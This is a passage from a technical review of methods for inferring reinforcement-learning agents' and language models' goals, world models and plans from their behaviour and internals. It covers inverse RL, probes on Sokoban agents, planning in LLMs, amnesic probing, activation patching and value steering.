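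Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a ten-by-ten grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five squares had a reward of 1. The best method that used a single maze still had a worst error above 5 on average. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible worked better.

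Cao and colleagues need only two settings, which may differ in their dynamics or in the agent's discount factor. The reward must be the same in both, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for every state and action, but only two unknown values for every state. If the actions' effects vary enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the effects are too similar, the equations may have many solutions, or small errors in the estimated policies may cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which two discount factors in the same environment are enough to determine the reward this way.

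These results assume that the agent keeps the same reward and acts optimally for it in every setting, apart from the deliberate randomness in Cao and colleagues' model. But a frozen network may fail to adapt when the dynamics change. Arghal and colleagues' language model picked up useless keys. If it was acting optimally, the keys must have been worth something to it, but it may just have followed a habit from situations where keys are useful. Changing the discount factor usually requires training a new agent, which may learn a different goal.

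### Knowledge that fits many goals

The Bellman equation relates values, rewards and dynamics, so if two of them are known, it may be possible to solve for the third. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, solve for the dynamics. They take an agent trained on several goals, together with the reward for each, and look for probabilities P that satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)] for every goal g, summed over all next states s′

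The dynamics are the same for every goal, so each goal adds an equation for the same unknown transition probabilities. In a maze with one goal, all squares at the same distance from it have the same value, so the values can't show which of those squares an action leads to. The values for a second goal elsewhere will usually distinguish some of them.

If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If outcomes are random, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost any choice of rewards. Values for one goal under many policies and discount factors are not, in general, a substitute for values for many goals.

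In practice, fewer goals can be enough to recover the dynamics. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The agents' Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012, possibly because errors shared by successive values partly cancel in the Bellman equation. Policies trained entirely in the recovered model were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, although the original agents had learned only about positions.

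Letcher and colleagues then trained two agents to drive a car in a hilly landscape, one with goals for the car's position and the other with goals for its velocity. The recovered models were nearly identical, and about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Someone who had only the two models could not tell which agent had been trained to reach positions. The method can't recover the goals either, because it needs the rewards as input. They tested it only on agents that learn Q-values and can observe the full state, and did not test it in very large environments.

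An agent trained on a single reward can also have a value function that reflects how its world works. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls. The researchers edited single details of the agent's observations and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed.

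The agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6 per cent of 3,483 situations where the agent was about to collect a diamond, the critic valued having both the diamond and the pickaxe above having only one or neither. It also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of cases. Visible water usually added most to the critic's value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

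These tests avoid the circularity of a TD probe because the experimenters read the agent's own critic instead of fitting a probe to a new cumulant. They are good evidence that the critic responds to combinations of objects and needs, but weaker evidence for a world model. A critic could pass the diamond test with a simple rule that adds value when both objects are present, without representing what happens when the agent mines.

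The critic's values are also a poor guide to what the agent was rewarded for. When Naderi and colleagues gave the agent the inventory from late in an episode, the critic's estimate fell for both early and late scenes in 89.1 per cent of episodes. That inventory included pickaxes and stone. The agent had earned a reward for its first of each, so having them signals that fewer rewards remain. Someone who didn't know the reward might conclude from the drop that the agent disliked these items.

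The same problem affects how we interpret the agent's deaths. Of 10,000 episodes, 69 per cent ended with the agent walking into lava, which kills it without the usual penalty for losing health. Just before this, the predicted value was negative in 72 per cent of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99 per cent. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent was ending the episode to avoid further losses. The reward does favour this once few achievements remain. With their discount factor of 0.99, losing a health point and regaining it 20 steps later lowers the discounted return by about 0.018, while ending the episode avoids that loss.

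A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not step into the lava. But the penalty would also teach a careless agent to avoid lava, so this result doesn't show that the original agent's deaths were deliberate. A better test would be to refill the original agent's supplies at the edge of the lava and see whether it still stepped in.

Knowledge of this kind may be unavoidable in a capable agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an instruction and can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

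√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer estimates the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer, and its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. For an optimal agent and a transition with probability 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201.

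Here too, the experimenter supplies the goals, and the result is information about the environment. The theorem also weakens the evidence from a successful door probe, because an agent that can follow many different instructions has to encode how its actions lead to doors, exits and many other things.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For the more capable agents, they caution that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

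## Whether probes of future actions detect planning

To plan, an agent has to form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate their consequences and use the result to guide what it does. Researchers have looked for planning by training probes to predict actions an agent will take many steps later.

A probe can predict an agent's future actions accurately even if the agent doesn't plan. From cell 0, the corridor agent's next four actions are always "right", so a probe could predict all four without reading the hidden state. To show planning, a researcher also has to find that the network worked out a sequence of actions before carrying it out, and that this sequence affects what the agent then does. The second condition is needed because a network might work out a route and never use it.

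### From chess to Sokoban

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) was an early attempt to show that a network uses information about future moves, beyond showing that a probe can predict them. It studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual search procedure. In positions where the network favoured a single line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity on the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on its current move. The network was therefore using information about later moves, but this does not show that it compared alternatives, which planning also requires. Later studies used a simpler game, in which researchers could observe whole routes forming.

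That game is Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as one that traps a box in a corner, can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a recurrent network called a DRC. It has three layers, runs all of them three times before each move, and stores 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

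Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never".

These targets are close to general value functions. Suppose the cumulant is 1 when a box leaves a given square upwards, and the discount factor is 1 until a box leaves that square in any direction, then 0. The general value function is then the probability that the next box to leave the square goes up. Four such functions cover the four directions, and the remaining probability is that no box ever leaves the square. A TD probe could have learned these predictions, but Bush and colleagues labelled the squares from completed episodes and trained the probes on those labels, which avoids the distortions of bootstrapping. The probes' outputs are still predictions of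 events and need the same scrutiny as other predictions.

The probes did far better on hidden states than on the raw board. This baseline is weak, because each probe received only a single square or the three-by-three patch around it, and you can't tell from one square whether a box from the far side of the board will pass through it. Still, the comparison shows that the network brings information from the rest of the board to each square.

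### Routes that change before the agent moves

If we draw the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these arrows change as the network computed. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then switched to a longer one that did. In another, the network reassigned a box to a different target.

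The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the arrows came to match the agent's later behaviour better. A planner that refines its route would produce this result, but so would any forecast that takes several rounds to compute. The score only measures how well the arrows match the agent's later behaviour, so a bad route would score just as high if the agent followed it. The abandoned routes are better evidence that the network evaluates its options, although they are selected examples.

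Evidence from training also suggests that the agent plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The copies with more readable arrows solved more additional levels when given the extra thinking time.

The network forms arrows even on boards where the experimenters have removed the agent and nothing can push the boxes. So arrows don't always describe something that is about to happen, and finding a route in the hidden state doesn't by itself prove that the route controls anything.

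### Making the agent take the long way round

To test for control, Bush and colleagues edited the hidden state. Adding a probe's weights for one answer to the numbers stored for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the part of the hidden state belonging to the square, and w is the list of weights for, say, "down" or "never".

The experimenters built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to its target. The experimenters added "never" to squares along the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

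| Layer edited | Agent's walk, trained probe | Agent's walk, random weights | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly between sets of weights. Disturbing the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, so the trained probes' effect could also come partly from disruption.

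Disruption can't easily explain the rest, because the experimenters marked a direction on only one square of the long route and the agent still completed it. The probes also showed new arrows along that whole route, which suggests that the network worked out a different plan and then followed it. This is much stronger evidence than accurate prediction, and it covers all three requirements: the hidden state predicts later actions, the network computes a route, and the route guides what the agent does.

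### Good predictors that barely steer

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC agent and ran similar tests on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited the hidden state to change each probe's output and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

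| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the hidden state along its weights hardly ever changes which box the agent moves. The edits strongly support only one kind of plan, although the probes' predictions alone would have suggested that the network was using three or four.

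The gap between the average and best case for box directions is also informative. For the best case, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. The agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. When the researchers stopped editing, it usually abandoned the worse route and found a better one. An agent that merely carried out whatever route its hidden state contained would not resist such edits or look for a better route afterward.

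This agent also walks in circles, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The predicted plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers let the agent compute for six steps before moving at the start of a level, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also trained agents that lost less reward by standing still than by moving, and these agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still. Circling therefore seems to give the agent more time to compute.

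Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compares the values of several plans, and didn't find any. A linear probe that read the whole board accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the agent's own value estimate, depending on the layer. But a probe that read only the average of the hidden states over the board did almost as well, and probes that read one square at a time showed no sign of a separate value for each plan.

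The researchers think the whole-board probe is probably counting the squares the agent still has to walk. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 per step. Ignoring discounting, a 30-step solution with four boxes is worth 14 − 3 = 11, and a 50-step solution is worth 9. Once the network has a complete route, the route's length almost determines the value. A TD probe trained on the game's reward would probably score just as well here, and it too might be measuring route length.

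### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism and found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each layer, and 59 of these, which the researchers call "path channels", record future movements. For example, one might be high wherever a box will move right.

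When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 41.3 per cent when they did this to only 37 randomly chosen path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 non-path channels. Long-term memory for the plan is therefore mostly in the path channels.

The network's weights explain how the routes grow:

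- Some weights respond to boxes and targets on the board and switch on the path channels next to them.
- Others copy that activity one square further along, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The copying weights carry it back along the path and erase the steps that led there.
- Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

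The group found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they trained independently. They also enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the copying weights by a factor of 1.4, although it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, counting the outer wall.

Editing the path channels directly redirected the agent's own movements in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probe had put weight on path channels and also on channels that only varied with them. Training a probe to predict does not favour the channels that cause the agent's movements over those that are only correlated with them.

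In 2024 the group concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The later account shows that partial routes do compete, but the winner doesn't necessarily have the highest expected reward. This counts as planning if evaluation includes erasing blocked routes and letting the rest compete, but not if planning requires an explicit estimate of each plan's value.

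### What a prompt already determines

Language models are harder to study because nobody can draw their plans on a board. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural-network probes on hidden states from the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted the response's length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, the option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts. All did better than chance, including on a different data set for the same task.

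Dong and colleagues call this "response planning", but the prompt may determine these features even if the model has no plan. A hard mathematics problem takes more steps than an easy one, and a story about a pond is more likely to feature a duck than a camel. Their models also always wrote the most probable next token, so the prompt fixed the whole response, and every feature of it was in principle predictable from the prompt whether or not the model had worked it out in advance. A fairer comparison than random guessing would be a separate model that predicts the features from the same prompts.

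When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probe's. This shows only that the hidden state contains information the model can't report, though it could be read as evidence of a plan. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why a hidden state might help to predict later text. The model may do extra work at one token that doesn't help to predict the next token but will help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help to predict the next token may also be useful for later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. For instance, recognising that a text is in French helps to predict the next word and every word after it.

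To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens could not change how the model computed earlier hidden states, so training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. On an artificial task that rewarded preparation, ordinary models clearly pre-cached. On natural text, the results for small models fitted breadcrumbs better, and larger models pre-cached more. Pre-caching isn't necessarily planning either, since a model can store part of a calculation for later without evaluating possible actions.

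### Preparing the way for a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it both to produce that word or idea and to write a context leading up to it. They point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though this task needs no planning.

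They repeated Dong and colleagues' story experiment with a causal test. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. A probe on Llama 3 8B predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. The researchers then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the hidden states at the end of one, in every layer, with those from the other. If those states stored the choice of animal, the first prompt should now have produced the second prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.

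This result doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could have stored its choice elsewhere in the prompt. But in the stories, the words before each animal showed no sign of planning either. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives could describe many other animals.

A simpler task gave positive results. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is…", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

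The researchers broke the networks' activity into sparse features, as Demircan and colleagues had done with Llama, and found features for the coming word, such as "accountant". Where the model had been right, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effect shrank when the researchers stopped the features from influencing other features, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through intermediate features that promote "an".

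This is planning over a very short distance, and it doesn't appear in every case. A similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" mostly failed because the models had few features for the upcoming word.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyming word in advance, and that changing this representation changed both the word and the line leading up to it. In the larger Qwen-3 models, replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words in between changed too, but they didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so these models chose a rhyme in advance without planning the rest of the line around it.

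Both kinds of planning improved with model size, and the largest model in the causal tests had 14 billion parameters. The results therefore probably understate what today's much larger models can do. However, even a clear plan for a word such as "accountant" reveals little about the model's goals, because that is just the word that fits the sentence.

### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a maze drawn in text. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in writing before each move. The researchers trained probes on its hidden states just before and just after this reasoning.

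Some of the probes reconstructed the maze. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70 to 75 per cent of cells, compared with only 39 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. After the reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

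A separate decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It couldn't use one predicted move to predict the next, so it is less likely to have constructed a coherent route itself.

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model holds a rough long-range plan before it reasons and then concentrates on the next move. But random guessing is too weak a baseline for the longer predictions. Suppose an agent chooses its first move at random from four directions, then repeats its previous move 80 per cent of the time. A decoder that always predicted five moves to the right would be correct about 10 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.8⁴) with no knowledge of the maze. We'd need to know how often the real agent walks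 in straight lines before treating 7.3 per cent accuracy as evidence of a plan.

Larger decoders did not do consistently better, which the researchers take as a sign that the decoders weren't solving the mazes themselves. But the decoders had only 3,000 routes to learn from, so the larger ones may have overfitted. Probes can also miss a lot. After reasoning, the model has almost always settled on its move, but the decoder identifies that move only two times out of three.

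The maps help interpret mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches are luck, since one or two of the four moves are optimal in most cells. The rest may be purposeful moves based on a mistaken map.

There is some evidence that this model's hidden states predict its later moves, but not that a plan at the positions where the probes decoded maps and plans guides those moves. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced hidden states with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the move. Editing one layer at the positions the probes had used had no effect.

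### When a plan shows what it is for

A researcher can know an agent's complete plan and still not know its goal. A plan for the corridor would run through the door to the exit, and reading every step wouldn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the door or the exit. Bush and colleagues' edits don't identify the goal either, because they changed the agent's route but the boxes still ended up on the targets.

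To learn about the goal, an experimenter has to vary where the plan ends or how the agent evaluates it. In the Sokoban circuit, routes grow backwards from the targets, which shows where plans end. If the experimenter moves a target and the routes follow it, the agent is planning for the target rather than for a familiar part of the board.

Researchers could run a similar test with the useless key that Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes picked up. In mazes with two equally short paths to the goal and the key on one of them, the model took the key 67 per cent of the time. If the decoded plan led to the key, and changed to follow the key when someone moved it, that would suggest that the model was planning to collect it. If the plan led straight to the goal but the model still went towards the key, habit would be the better explanation.

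Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the Sokoban agent's path channels doesn't weaken as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target first, and they exploited this to get it to choose the longer one. Varying the evaluation in this way corrected the natural guess that the agent values saving steps, which was based on its usual choice and on a training reward that penalized every step.

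## Whether the agent uses the value that a probe can read

An agent's network can contain an accurate estimate of value that has no effect on its actions. This is normal in actor-critic training, the family of methods that includes PPO, where the policy is called the actor. During training, the actor's weights move in the direction

∇J = E[ Σ γ^t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | history) ]

Here π is the policy, the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average action in that situation. The critic enters the formula only through A_t. After training, the updates stop and the actor chooses actions from π alone. In the asymmetric form of *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, an algorithm that *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on, the actor likewise runs during and after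 training, but the critic runs only during training.

The critic may even use information that the actor doesn't have. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, trained a simulated drone to chase another. The pursuer received only a small camera image, while its critic received the true state of both drones and a label for the evader's flying pattern. The critic also read the pursuer's memory, but the critic's errors could not change that memory, so it was much like a TD probe with extra inputs. The extra inputs matter because the pursuer can have the same memory in two situations with different expected returns.

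Other agents do use values when they act. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so distorting its estimates would change its behaviour.

### Value information inside the actor

In many agents, the actor and critic share most of their layers and differ only in their outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the actor needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns. A probe on the shared layers may therefore find features that serve only the critic.

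Giving the actor and critic separate networks doesn't remove value information from the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and shared networks on 16 video games. With PPO, the separate actor's hidden states carried 37 per cent more information about value than the shared network's did. This was because the critic had influenced training so that the agent collected experience in which the observations carried more information about value, not because the actor had become better at extracting it.

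Garcin and colleagues also give an example in which knowing the value perfectly doesn't help an agent choose an action. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a reward for every correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. For an agent that never makes mistakes, the value depends only on how many parts are left. An agent that knew this value and nothing else couldn't tell whether the part in front of it was defective, and its best policy would be to reject every part.

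### Erasing what a probe reads

The simplest intervention for testing whether a network uses some information is ablation, which replaces some of the activations with zeros or averages. Amnesic probing is more selective. It removes only the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this edit, the probe gives the same output for every state, but the hidden states may still contain the information. In the corridor, the hidden state for cell 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the door probe's weights are (0.81, 0.9, 1, 0, 0). The edit turns that hidden state into roughly (−0.33, −0.36, 0.59, 0, 0). A new probe with weights (−0.10, −0.01, 0.09, −0.91, −0.91) and a constant of 0.91 reproduces every door prediction exactly from the edited states. If the agent behaved as before, we couldn't tell whether it had never used the information or still had it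 in another form.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the removal. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

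| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
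| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

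The random comparison matters in the first row because BERT's hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in it. Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed property as an explicit label and retrained the final word-prediction step. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

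### What damage can't identify

Even when ablation does far more harm than a random edit, the harm doesn't show what the removed feature represented. Suppose a corridor agent has to know its position so that it can stop in cell 2 and press a button, and a door probe can read the door prediction from that position. If an experimenter erases the position information, the agent will miss the button because it no longer knows where it is. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the agent had been using an estimate of the door's value. The same doubt applies to the value neurons whose removal stopped a language model from solving mathematics problems.

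Putting the network in a state it never normally enters can also do damage. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hidden states that lie within a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The rest of the network may respond to such a state through pathways that natural states never activate.

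Grant and colleagues measured such shifts in three common intervention methods. They stress that a result can still be right despite a shift, since the part that changed may have no effect on later layers. But an unnatural state can also produce the predicted behaviour for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works.

Finding no damage is inconclusive too. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to produce the same behaviour.

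### An agent that follows an edited cheese

Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the network needs some information, patching tests whether different information would change the agent's behaviour. The experimenter can therefore predict a specific change in advance, and that change is less likely to occur by chance than general damage to behaviour.

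*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early success with this method. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a simple model using three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

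About halfway through the network, the hidden state consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with the values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by encoding the cheese's location.

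Setting a single number in one of these channels to 5.5 was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This is called steering, which means adding to or overwriting a hidden state to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Steering didn't work everywhere, and it was harder to send the agent to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

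Another edit subtracted the difference between the hidden states with and without cheese, and the agent then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the same difference didn't make it seek cheese more. Mini and colleagues found that the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

These results are good evidence that the agent uses the cheese's location to decide where to go. The researchers changed the agent's information about where the cheese was. The tendency to approach cheese is in the later layers, which turn that location into a movement. The researchers also did not find a value signal, because the channels mark the cheese's location, which a network that avoided cheese would also need to mark.

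### Good values and bad choices

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to value information when a language model chooses badly. They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which had extra training for the tasks.

In the first task, the agent must cross a five-by-five grid to a goal within 24 steps. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far as free or blocked. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal in 12.6 per cent of the mazes and alternated between the same moves at some point in 81.2 per cent. The other two models succeeded more than half the time.

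In the second task, WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction, such as a media player under a certain price. It has 15 steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well its purchase fits.

Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from before the model started its answer. They used a different target in each task:

- In the grid, the value of a move was minus the length of the shortest path from the next cell to the goal, with unseen cells treated as free.
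- In WebShop, the value of clicking a product was the average reward over 40 sampled continuations, in which the model carried on as it normally would. The probe learned to pick the better of two products.

Neither probe used TD learning, so bootstrapping can't explain the results. The grid target measures how far a competent walker would have to go to reach the goal. It isn't a value function for the agent's own policy, because the smaller Qwen model would probably never get there from most positions.

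They then compared the probe's choice with the model's.

| Task and model | Model right | Probe right | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
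| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, nearly all the models' mistakes occurred where the probe could read the right answer. In WebShop, the models picked the better product about half the time, roughly what chance would give. This may be partly because the researchers kept only pages where repeated sampling produced clicks on at least two different products, which excluded cases where a model always made the same choice.

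Luo and colleagues call this gap "value-policy dissociation". If it is real, reading a value from a hidden state can badly mislead someone trying to infer an agent's goal. The grid probe would suggest that the agent was trying to take the shortest route when it was walking in circles.

### Two directions for steering

If the models have the right values but don't act on them, strengthening those values might improve their choices. Luo and colleagues first pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction, just far enough to change the probe's output by the intended amount. This had little effect on the models' preferences. Larger pushes in the same direction worked in some layers, but not in a consistent pattern.

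Their second method, Natural Value Transport, learns how hidden states change when values change. In the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. In WebShop, they compared two products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B that predicts the difference in hidden states, Δh, from the difference in values, Δv:

B = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖², plus a penalty on large entries

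To favour an action, they added B times the desired change in value to the hidden state. In later layers, this edit shifted the models' preferences towards the action with the higher decoded value more consistently than the probe's direction did. Scrambled versions of the learned edit and random directions, all scaled to the same size, did not reproduce the pattern, so the effect depended on the edit's direction as well as its size.

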